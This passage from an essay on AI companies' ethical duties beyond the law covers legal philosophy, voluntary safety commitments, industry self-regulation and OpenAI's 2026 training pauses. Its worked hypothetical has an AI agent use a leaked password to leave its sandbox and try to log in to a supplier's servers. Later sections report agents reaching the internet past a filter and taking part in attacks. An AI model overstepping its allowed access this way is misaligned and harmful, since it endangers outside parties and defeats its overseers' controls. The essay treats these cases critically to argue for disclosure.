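so leaving would make sense only if compliance cost more than the profit on those sales. Moving is much more attractive when the duty depends on where research takes place. A cap on computing power for research, like the one in SB 27, could create that incentive if a company could avoid it by shifting experiments to another state or country.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), a research review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, found that strict environmental rules had small effects on where companies traded and invested, compared with factors such as transport costs and the supply of workers. But factories are hard to move. When New York introduced a demanding licence for cryptocurrency businesses in 2015, several of them, including the exchange Kraken, stopped serving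 customers in the state.

Frontier developers are in between, since they can copy code to another country in minutes but cannot move researchers, electricity supplies and data centres so easily. Some have held back products instead of relocating. In 2024 Meta declined to release a new model in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, but continued to develop it elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco since SB 53 took effect, but that law costs them so little that their staying is hardly a test of the claim. A cap on frontier research would be a much better test, but no American state has imposed one yet.

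## Acting responsibly where no law requires it

When no rule covers an event, or nobody outside the company can learn of it, people inside the company decide what happens next. Some will do only what the law can force them to do, while others will act with *moral integrity*, which means consistently acting on one's ethical commitments, even when no law requires it or when it requires sacrifice.

### The bad man and the red light

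Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., a Massachusetts judge who later joined the US Supreme Court, described the first attitude in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He argued that anyone who wants to know what the law is should look at it as a "bad man" would. The bad man doesn't care about right and wrong, but he wants to stay out of prison and keep his money, so he asks only what the courts are likely to do to him. To him, a legal duty is a prediction that he will suffer if he does or fails to do something, and a fine is no different from a tax of the same amount.

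An AI company executive who cared only about penalties would treat the fines in SB 53 as a cost of doing business and multiply each one by the chance of getting caught, as in Becker's theory of deterrence.

Holmes wasn't recommending this attitude. He denied being cynical and called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life". He used the bad man to separate law from morality, because words such as "duty" and "malice" belong to both and mean different things in each. In *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, David Luban (1997) argues that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his conclusions. The idea is still a good way to test a statute, because a legislator should want to know how a company with no scruples would respond.

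The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that theories like this missed most of what rules do. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined someone who watches a traffic light and learns to predict that cars will stop when it turns red. The drivers, however, see the red light as a reason to stop. Hart called their attitude the "internal point of view". People who take it accept a rule as a standard for their own conduct and for criticising other people's.

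He also pointed out that a person can have an obligation without any risk of punishment. A man who has bribed the police and the court may still have a duty to report for military service. That would be a contradiction if a duty were only a prediction of punishment. By the same reasoning, a developer that could hide a critical safety incident perfectly would still have a duty to report it.

Scott Shapiro (2006) explains in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* that people can take the internal point of view toward a rule without acting from conscience. They can accept it out of long-term self-interest, tradition or a wish to fit in, and a judge may apply the law just to collect a salary. A developer could accept SB 53 because a good record with regulators helps it sell to banks.

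Accepting a rule also helps only in the cases it covers. California officials decided that the Hugging Face hack was not reportable, so a company that fully accepted SB 53 could have kept quiet about a similar event. To act with integrity, the company would have to consider why the reporting rule exists and serve that purpose even when the wording doesn't apply.

### Duty and aspiration

In *The Morality of Law*, Lon Fuller (1964) distinguished the morality of duty from the morality of aspiration. The morality of duty covers the basic requirements of living together, and people deserve blame for failing to meet them. The morality of aspiration starts from the best that people can achieve, and someone who falls short of it has missed an opportunity but done no wrong. Fuller borrowed Adam Smith's comparison of duties to the rules of grammar, which can be exact, and of higher virtues to good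 writing, which no set of rules can guarantee.

Fuller pictured a scale running from the most obvious duties up to the highest achievements, with a pointer marking where duty ends. California's legislators set the pointer low in SB 53, which requires companies to have a plan, be honest about it and file a few reports. They could have set it higher, but no legislature could sensibly fine a company for failing to do the best safety research imaginable.

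Some conduct that the law doesn't require is still a basic duty. If a company knows that its AI agent has tried to break into someone's computers, it should warn the owner even if no statute requires it. Other voluntary conduct, such as paying for university safety research, may well be generous. Companies have an interest in blurring this distinction, because then anything the law doesn't demand looks like generosity, even warning people about a danger the company created for them.

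### What companies owe beyond compliance

People often argue that if companies won't behave responsibly, legislators should pass more laws. Christopher Stone, an American law professor, reversed this argument in *Where the Law Ends* (1975). He thought the law was failing to control large companies, so society also needed those companies to be responsible. Steven Hirschtick (1976), in *The Conscience of a Corporation*, a review of the book, sets out Stone's reasons:

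- A fine falls on the company and its scattered shareholders, and often doesn't directly affect the managers who made the decision.
- Each department has its own targets, and the law is a small part of what its staff think about.
- Staff may keep bad news from their superiors, whose ignorance can then protect them in court.
- Even if a court holds an individual liable, insurance or the company may pay.

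In an AI company, a product team with a launch date to meet might describe a failed safety test to its managers as "mostly resolved". The board could then honestly tell a regulator that it knew of no serious problem.

In *Managing for Organizational Integrity* (1994), Lynn Sharp Paine of Harvard Business School proposed that companies go beyond what she called a compliance strategy, in which lawyers try to prevent lawbreaking through training, close supervision and penalties. Her integrity strategy keeps those controls, but senior managers lead it, and the company builds its own standards into ordinary decisions about budgets, pay and promotion.

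One of her examples was the retailer Sears. In 1992 customers and officials in more than 40 states accused its car repair centres of selling people work they didn't need. Managers had introduced quotas and commissions that pressured staff to sell, though they had not told anyone to cheat. Paine estimated that the settlement cost about $60 million. An AI developer would risk a similar failure if it paid bonuses for meeting launch dates but not for finding faults, however good its ethics training was.

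The philosopher Luciano Floridi used the term "soft ethics" for what an organisation should do after it has complied with the law. In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018), he compared this to a game, where knowing the rules doesn't tell you how to play well. "Hard ethics" helps people write or challenge laws. Floridi thought soft ethics worked only where the law was already reasonably good, because complying with an unjust law is a poor start. The frontier laws seem to meet that condition, since their main fault is how much they leave out. But a company can use its good behaviour to argue that it needs no further regulation, which Floridi later called "ethics lobbying".

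In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath is more specific about what companies owe and to whom. He argues that society lets companies pursue profit because competition usually leads to better products and lower prices. This justification doesn't apply when the profit comes from a market failure, such as pollution that harms other people or a defect that customers can't detect. Ideally the law would prevent all such profits, but laws are slow to pass and expensive to enforce. Heath concludes that companies have a moral duty not to exploit the market failures that remain.

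Closed AI systems create both of these failures, because outsiders bear some of the risk and the developer knows far more about that risk than they do. Heath also thinks companies shouldn't oppose regulation that would correct a market failure. By that standard, the companies that spent millions fighting SB 53 needed a better reason than profit, such as evidence that the bill wouldn't reduce risk.

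Under Heath's theory, companies have fairly few duties. They may keep whatever they earn by selling good products, and they don't have to take on social causes. This makes the theory practical, but less helpful for questions that aren't mainly about market failures, such as whether Anthropic was right to limit the military's lawful use of its models.

### Who can have integrity

Hirschtick observed in his review that a corporation feels no guilt, and some philosophers conclude that only people can be moral agents. Peter French disagreed in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), arguing that a company's procedures can produce decisions that don't belong to any one person. A company can keep a commitment without having feelings. A rule that forbids a launch until someone has investigated a failed test can outlast the chief executive who approved it, although someone still has to notice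 when the rules have missed something.

Pope Leo XIV raised a related concern about AI itself in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), a speech at the Vatican on 30 October. He warned that giving AI systems legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people confronting a faceless entity. People injured by large companies can already be in that position.

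Stone wanted to make particular people answerable. According to Hirschtick, Stone proposed that a federal commission appoint public directors to the boards of the 262 largest companies. These directors would work half-time with their own staff, check whether the company was obeying the law and take calls from whistleblowers. Stone also wanted the law to define certain critical jobs and punish people who did them badly, even if no one had yet been harmed. He noted that a company needs a qualified lawyer to represent it in court but can choose anyone to evaluate its laboratory data.

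A frontier developer's directors could voluntarily make one senior person responsible for investigating internal AI incidents and let that person report to the board without going through the product teams. Stone expected such reforms to achieve less if a company's culture stayed the same, so directors have good reason to look at pay and promotion too.

Engineers often see a problem first but have the least power to act on it. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, acted with integrity by advising against the launch because cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. But their managers had the final say. One senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its advice. The shuttle broke apart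 the next day, killing all seven people on board.

An engineer at an AI company who sees a problem can record what happened, refuse to sign a false statement, report the problem internally or resign. Going to the authorities is riskier when whistleblower laws don't cover it.

### A near miss below every threshold

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased AI agent to test its own software. One Friday night the agent finds a password an engineer left in a file. It uses the password to get out of its restricted environment, then tries to log in to the servers of a small payroll company the developer uses. The attempts fail. After 11 minutes the job stops because it reaches a spending limit the finance team set to control costs. The agent has recorded every step openly, and an engineer reads the log on Monday.

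No American frontier AI law requires the developer to report the failed logins, because nobody was harmed, the model's weights are safe, and the agent didn't deceive anyone. The developer's European lawyers conclude that a few failed logins are not a serious incident under EU law. Its contract with the payroll company requires it to disclose only successful intrusions.

The company could work through five questions, which combine the ideas above with recent proposals for AI law. None of these writers set them out as a procedure.

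1. Who bears the risk?
2. What would those people want to know?
3. What would a rule written today probably require?
4. Could the company defend its choice in public?
5. What should it commit to before the next case?

The payroll company bears much of the risk, along with the workers whose bank details it holds. None of them agreed to it. Other developers' agents may have the same fault, which puts many more people at risk. To see how much this matters, suppose five developers each have ten such escapes a year, and each escape independently has a 2% chance of causing $20 million in damage to outsiders. The chance that one developer causes at least one serious accident in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Across all five developers it is

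1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

The expected damage from one developer's agents is 10 × 0.02 × $20 million = $4 million a year. If it would have to pay for that damage, it has a financial reason to spend $1 million on preventing most of it. Warning the other four developers is different. Suppose the warning costs $3 million in legal work and bad publicity, and halves their escapes from 40 to 20. It would save outsiders

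20 × 0.02 × $20 million = $8 million,

but save the developer nothing. These figures are invented, but they show where integrity has to do the work. Self-interest is enough to get the fault repaired, but not to get anyone else warned.

The people at risk would want different information. The payroll company would want to know when the attempts happened and which accounts the agent tried, so it could check its own logs. Other developers would want to know how the agent got out and that only a spending limit stopped it. The public would want to know that the safeguards had failed, but would have less need for technical details that might help an attacker.

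The structural engineer William LeMessurier faced a similar question in 1978, when he learned that a strong storm could bring down the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper whose structure he had designed. He risked his reputation by telling the owners and the city, and welders strengthened the joints at night. But the public didn't learn how serious the danger had been until The New Yorker reported it in 1995. Engineering courses often teach the case as an example of integrity, but it was at best a partial one, because people living nearby would surely have wanted to know about the danger while a hurricane was approaching that September.

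On the third question, the evidence favours reporting, since AB 1 and the rules Arnold and Llerena propose would both probably cover an escape like this one. AB 1 may never pass, and a company shouldn't treat every bill as law. But a rule the company imagines for itself will probably be one that suits it, so it should look at serious proposals from other people.

Immanuel Kant proposed a version of the fourth question in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person doing it could not openly state the principle behind it. Here the company would have to say something like, "Our agent tried to break into a supplier's computers, and we told nobody because the law didn't require it," which few companies would want to publish.

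Paine described how senior executives at the investment bank Salomon Brothers learned in 1991 that a trader had submitted a false bid in an auction of US government debt, but waited months to tell the authorities. The bank's lawyers found no law that had required disclosure, but the executives still had to resign when the delay became public. Paine put the bank's total losses at nearly $1 billion.

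Kant's test does allow some secrets. The company could withhold the details of its security systems, because it could openly defend a policy of not helping attackers.

Taken together, the answers support a plan like this:

| When | Who learns | What the company tells them |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Payroll company | Times, accounts and the agent's full activity on its servers |
| Within three days | California's Office of Emergency Services | What happened, why it stopped and what is still unknown |
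| Within a month | Other developers | How the agent got out and how to prevent it |
| After the repair | The public | A short account without details that would help an attacker |

California's public records exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents, so a voluntary report to the state about something less serious may not stay confidential. The company should ask about this before it sends sensitive details, but this uncertainty is no reason to delay telling the payroll company.

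The fifth question matters because the next near miss may come a week before a major release, when the company will be more tempted to stay silent. It could decide now that any attempt by its agents to enter outside systems will trigger the same steps, and that someone with no stake in the release will make the decisions. If it put this promise in its published safety framework, SB 53 would require it to keep the promise or publicly justify changing it.

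This case was fairly easy. It would have been harder if the log had shown a fault in the model's training that would take six months to fix. The same people would bear the risk and want to know about it, but a new rule might not require a six-month delay, and reasonable people could defend either choice. The company could use the questions to explain its decision, but it would still have to rely on its own judgment to make it.

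### Objections to relying on conscience

In a 1970 essay for The New York Times Magazine, Milton Friedman argued that executives should not spend company money on social causes, because they would in effect be taxing the shareholders and deciding how to use the proceeds without having been elected to do so. This objection is more serious for AI, because a few executives may be making choices that affect billions of people.

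Friedman's objection is a weak argument against reporting the near miss, since the report would give elected governments information they lack and leave them to decide what to do with it. Friedman also said that companies should follow "ethical custom" as well as the law. His objection is much stronger when a company acts on its scruples in ways that limit what an elected government can do, as in the Pentagon dispute. An executive who takes the objection seriously should prefer actions that let accountable people decide, and should be wary of lobbying to prevent them from deciding.

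People also disagree about ethics. Some think a six-month delay could prevent a disaster, while others think it would hold back medicines that save lives. No procedure inside a company will settle that. But Stone argued that the public and informed business people would agree on some issues, such as the marketing of a drug with terrible side effects. It seems they would also agree that a company should warn a supplier if its AI agent tried to break into the supplier's servers.

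The risk of losing to less scrupulous competitors is real, but its size depends on how much business a company would lose through restraint. The warning would cost a company of OpenAI's size about two hours' revenue, so competition is a poor excuse for not sharing it. But a company that held back a model for six months could lose customers permanently, and a rival might then release something more dangerous. In that case, the company could support a law that binds all of them, or publicly offer to wait if its competitors did, though competition law limits what they could agree to.

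The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can inspect a company's motives. A company that complies out of fear usually looks the same as one that complies out of conviction. The two behave differently when no one is watching, which is much of the time with closed systems.

Outsiders can still check some of what a conscientious company does. Auditors who already sample a company's logs could also look for near misses, and check who decided how to respond and whether they met their own deadlines. Voluntarily disclosing something embarrassing is also some evidence of good faith, although a clever company might publish small failures to distract from large ones. The objection is therefore a good reason not to accept conscience as a substitute for verification. But conscience is still useful, because auditors can't read every log, and someone in the company has to take seriously the near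 misses that auditors don't see.

### What doctors have that AI engineers lack

Other professions don't rely on individual conscience alone. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford noted that at least 84 initiatives had produced ethical principles or similar guidance for AI. Many of these principles resembled those of medical ethics, but he argued that AI lacked four things that help doctors act on their principles.

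| Support | In medicine | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Shared aims and duties | Doctors owe a legal and moral duty to their patients | Developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with the public's |
| Professional history | Long-standing codes describe what a good doctor does | The field is young and its members come from many disciplines |
| Methods | Ethics committees and case reviews help turn principles into decisions | Few methods have a proven record |
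| Accountability | A doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose a licence | There is no licence to lose |

A nurse who catches a wrong dose just in time usually has an incident form to fill in and colleagues who expect her to do so. In Britain, professional guidance for doctors and nurses discusses whether to tell patients about near misses. An engineer at an AI company who finds a near miss in a log may have no such guidance and may have to guess how a manager will react.

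Some of this has improved since 2019, for example through SB 53's anonymous reporting channels, but nobody needs a professional licence to train a frontier model. Mittelstadt suggested licensing developers of high-risk AI and paying more attention to the ethics of organisations, since individual professionals control only part of what their employers do. A licence would give engineers a stronger reason to refuse a bad order, because obeying it could end their careers. But a licensing body would first need standards that most of the field accepted, and AI researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe.

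Leo XIV told his Vatican audience that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, that can put them into practice. In the translation in the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026), he called for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability". Mittelstadt was more doubtful about the principles, because people can endorse a word like "fairness" while meaning different things by it. The Pope's view fits the near miss better, since few people would deny that the payroll company deserved a warning, while Mittelstadt's fits the question of a six-month delay.

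Hart had a more general reason for thinking that good principles need institutions. He argued that unofficial rules can work on their own only in a small, close-knit community with a stable environment. Elsewhere, people need an agreed way to determine what the rules are, change them and decide whether someone has broken them. Frontier developers are few, and many of their staff know one another, but the developers compete fiercely and their technology changes every few months. If two of them disagreed about whether the failed logins were worth reporting, they would have no agreed way to settle it.

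## Whether voluntary restraint lasts, and what helps it last

An AI company that does more than the law requires can usually stop whenever it likes. Some AI companies have now had three years to keep or abandon their promises, and companies in older industries have had much longer.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights and publishing safety information. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

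Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and searched the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

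A zero did not necessarily mean that a company had broken a commitment. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences in public. Some signatories barely develop models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. The study measured how much outsiders could confirm, which was about half. It could not show whether the commitments had changed anyone's behaviour, since the companies might have done the same things without them.

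The commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit were more specific. Twenty companies promised to publish a safety framework, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Publication is easy to check, and according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published a framework.

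The other twelve published frameworks, but most committed themselves to little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The low scores partly reflect how new the field is, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much stronger promises were already possible. The widest gap was in governance, where AI companies could have borrowed from banks and airlines. Only Anthropic gave any detail about a senior executive responsible for managing these risks.

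The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers conduct as well as documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold.

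The grades depend heavily on who assigns them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several members of its panel share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights. Each reviewer also decided how much each indicator counted, and the institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable, because anyone can compare the old documents with the new ones.

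### How companies rewrite their own frameworks

Stelling and colleagues made that comparison for two companies that revised their frameworks in 2025. In February, xAI had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it had dropped that commitment and changed "would" to "may" in many places. Google DeepMind's earlier framework had a danger threshold for faster AI research, and gave twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The new version refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". It also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with its competitors' models, so one company's lower standards can give another a reason to lower its own. Neither company clearly justified the changes.

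Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, the same day Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the company three days to drop its limits on military use. The new version no longer implies, as earlier ones had, that Anthropic would stop developing and deploying models if it could not keep their risks acceptable. Anthropic explained the change at length.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. Governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. And some of the safeguards it would need for future models, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, were probably beyond any single company.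 One executive was blunter about competition, telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace an escape clause that began in 2023 as an exception for extreme emergencies. The second version of the policy widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. The clause was in a footnote, and the company did not correct people who believed the promise was firm.

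Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it as better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a public list of safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. But the goals are not binding, and the company mostly judges its own progress. A pause would also have warned governments much more convincingly than a report that risk is too high and development will continue.

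Anthropic kept one expensive promise and withdrew another in the same week. One possible explanation is that the limits on military use were clear, and the company could keep them by refusing. The promise to pause depended on disputed measurements and on what rivals did. If that is right, promises should last longer when it is clear what triggers them.

Companies have tightened their policies too. Google DeepMind's new framework covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use, which the index counts as progress. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that a developer should have to document why a frontier training run is safe before continuing it.

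### Chemicals, air pollution and nuclear power

After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. From 1989 their trade association required all members to take part, but for years it sent no outside inspectors and did not punish members that ignored the programme.

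In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care using official records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996. After adjusting for facility size and industry, they found that members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than their industry peers were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, a careless company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied 3,278 plants, using a method designed to account for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They estimated that the programme raised members' pollution by about 16% compared with similar non-member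 plants.

The Seoul commitments resemble early Responsible Care in that nobody inspects the signatories or expels those that break their promises. But nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study on AI companies, because frontier developers have no duty to publish a standard measure of risk. The study drew on emissions reports, which federal law required from chemical plants whether or not they had joined Responsible Care.

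In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act followed through on commitments to regulate themselves between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that looked for their own violations, disclosed them and fixed them. Facilities that committed to do this were more likely to follow through when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when the facilities had volunteered without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with bad records were less likely to follow through.

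These were statistical associations, and a breach of an air pollution permit is much easier to define than a dangerous AI experiment. Still, the study is a reason to expect more from a careful developer that is inspected regularly than from a careless one that makes promises while prosecutors are investigating it. It also suggests that inspection and conscience work better together than either alone.

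The American nuclear industry has a better record. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how it worked. Teams that included experienced staff from other plants inspected and graded each plant every year or two. INPO then showed the grades to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face the others. Bad grades could also affect a plant's insurance.

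INPO could be forceful. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO told the owner's board that its plans for reform were inadequate, and senior executives soon left. Across the industry, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. Some of the credit belongs to the commission, which also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Both INPO and the commission missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

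A disaster at one AI developer could bring restrictions on all of them, so each has some stake in the others' safety. The US nuclear industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had two advantages that a similar body for AI would lack at the start. In INPO's early years, most nuclear companies were regional monopolies and could share their mistakes without losing customers, whereas AI companies sell similar products to the same people. INPO was also backed by a regulator that could close any plant. An AI body could still copy INPO's inspections by people who know the work, and its confidential grades, which every chief executive sees.

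### Four tests of integrity

Some conduct is better evidence of integrity than other conduct. A claim to integrity is more believable if it passes four tests:

1. It costs the company something.
2. The company promised it in advance.
3. Outsiders can check it.
4. It survives competition.

Voluntary actions that cost a company money are better evidence of sincerity because insincere companies are less likely to copy them. As an example with invented percentages, suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of insincere ones would publish a set of principles, publication raises the probability that this company is sincere from 50% to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If 60% of sincere companies but only 10% of insincere ones would delay a valuable product, a delay raises it to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%.

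An advance promise prevents a company from doing what suits it and justifying it with a principle afterwards. Outside checks matter because without them a careless member of a voluntary programme can look like a careful one, as Responsible Care showed. The last test is whether the company maintains its restraint when a rival does not follow.

A company can fail a test and still be sincere. Warning a supplier about a near miss may take very little effort, and nobody can promise to deal with every surprise.

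### OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI did several things in 2026 that no American AI law required, and they do unevenly on these tests.

| Act | Cost | Promised in advance | Outsiders can check | Survives competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing its role in the Hugging Face attack (July) | High, but hard to avoid | No clear promise | Partly | Yes, rivals made similar disclosures |
| Asking California to strengthen SB 53 (August) | Low so far | No | Yes | Not yet tested |
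| Two-week training pause (announced in August) | Substantial | Yes, in part | Very little | Briefly |
| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | Substantial | No clear public promise | Very little | Briefly |

The disclosure exposed OpenAI to investigations and lawsuits, but staying silent would also have been risky because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and contacted OpenAI. An incident in May, when OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, may better show how the company behaves when nobody is asking. The public learned of that incident from Reuters, according to Mission Local. OpenAI later admitted in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which a company concerned only with its legal defence might have left out.

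OpenAI then asked California, on 21 August, to make SB 53 require developers to strengthen their security and to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to break into other people's systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it.

Critics suspected that OpenAI wanted to raise its rivals' costs. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said the extra staff and technology required could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He also thought the protections might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between the two views. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned Newsom that large firms could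 absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not.

The moat argument is weaker than it seems for start-ups, because SB 53's heavier duties do not apply to smaller companies. It is more convincing for other large developers. Three days before the request, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had announced similar monitoring for the company's own training, using roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI was therefore asking the state to make its rivals adopt a measure it had already chosen for itself. The request may be good policy, but it is little evidence of integrity. OpenAI's position on AB 1 will be better evidence, because that bill would put state-chosen evaluators inside its own offices.

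The August pause is better evidence. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. The company had found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. A published promise therefore seems to have influenced an expensive decision, although the Hugging Face attack had also made a pause more urgent.

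OpenAI paused even though its closest rival, Anthropic, did not. Four days before the announcement, Anthropic had said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, and the pause could be read as advertising, because it let OpenAI boast about how powerful its models were and take credit for slowing them down. OpenAI also released Astra in September, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was rewriting the framework that had called for the pause, which could make the framework stricter or looser.

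The second pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September an agent meant to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company said its safety case, a written argument for why the run was safe, had depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet. OpenAI had therefore written down beforehand what would count as a failure, even if it had not publicly promised to stop everything when one occurred.

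This pause is in some ways more impressive than the first, because the incident had caused no public scandal. But outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that training had stopped. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's current controls, including a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. An outside inspector could test such a system and compare the company's computing records with the dates of a claimed pause.

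Eleven days is also a short time. At METR's faster rate, the tasks a rival's models could complete would become about 6% longer in eleven days, but about 2.6 times as long during a six-month pause. OpenAI has shown that it will accept the smaller loss, which is weak evidence that it would accept the larger one.

OpenAI doubts that restraint by one company can last. In a December post summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. It proposed a series of capability limits that no company could exceed without showing that its safeguards were adequate, but did not say exactly where the first limit should be. OpenAI has also promised to develop voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support". On the evidence from Responsible Care, these standards will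 need inspections and penalties to achieve much.

### Pressure from staff

Researchers can make a company's restraint last longer because the company cannot easily replace them. In the summer of 2026, 1,134 people working in AI signed a letter asking the US government for a way to slow the AI race. One of them, who works at Google DeepMind, still wanted government intervention after OpenAI's August pause because they thought only the leading companies were in a position to slow down. "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" the employee asked, in remarks quoted by The Next Web.

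Others resigned. Mission Local reports that an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over safety, months after the company's lead safeguards researcher left in February. OpenAI lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior people who had worked on safety. These departures were not necessarily protests, but Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left OpenAI if there had been no pause.

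Employee pressure can influence a company for years, as it did at Google. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. The promise stayed on its website for almost seven years, until Google removed it in February 2025.

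Staff do not always push towards caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Many employees also own shares, which gives them a reason to want fast growth, especially before a public offering.

Resignation also weakens opposition inside the company. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about a problem are often the first to leave, and then they can no longer argue about it from inside. If ten people on a team of fifty would refuse to approve a risky training run and eight of them resign, only two objectors remain, and the company can approve its next risky run more easily.

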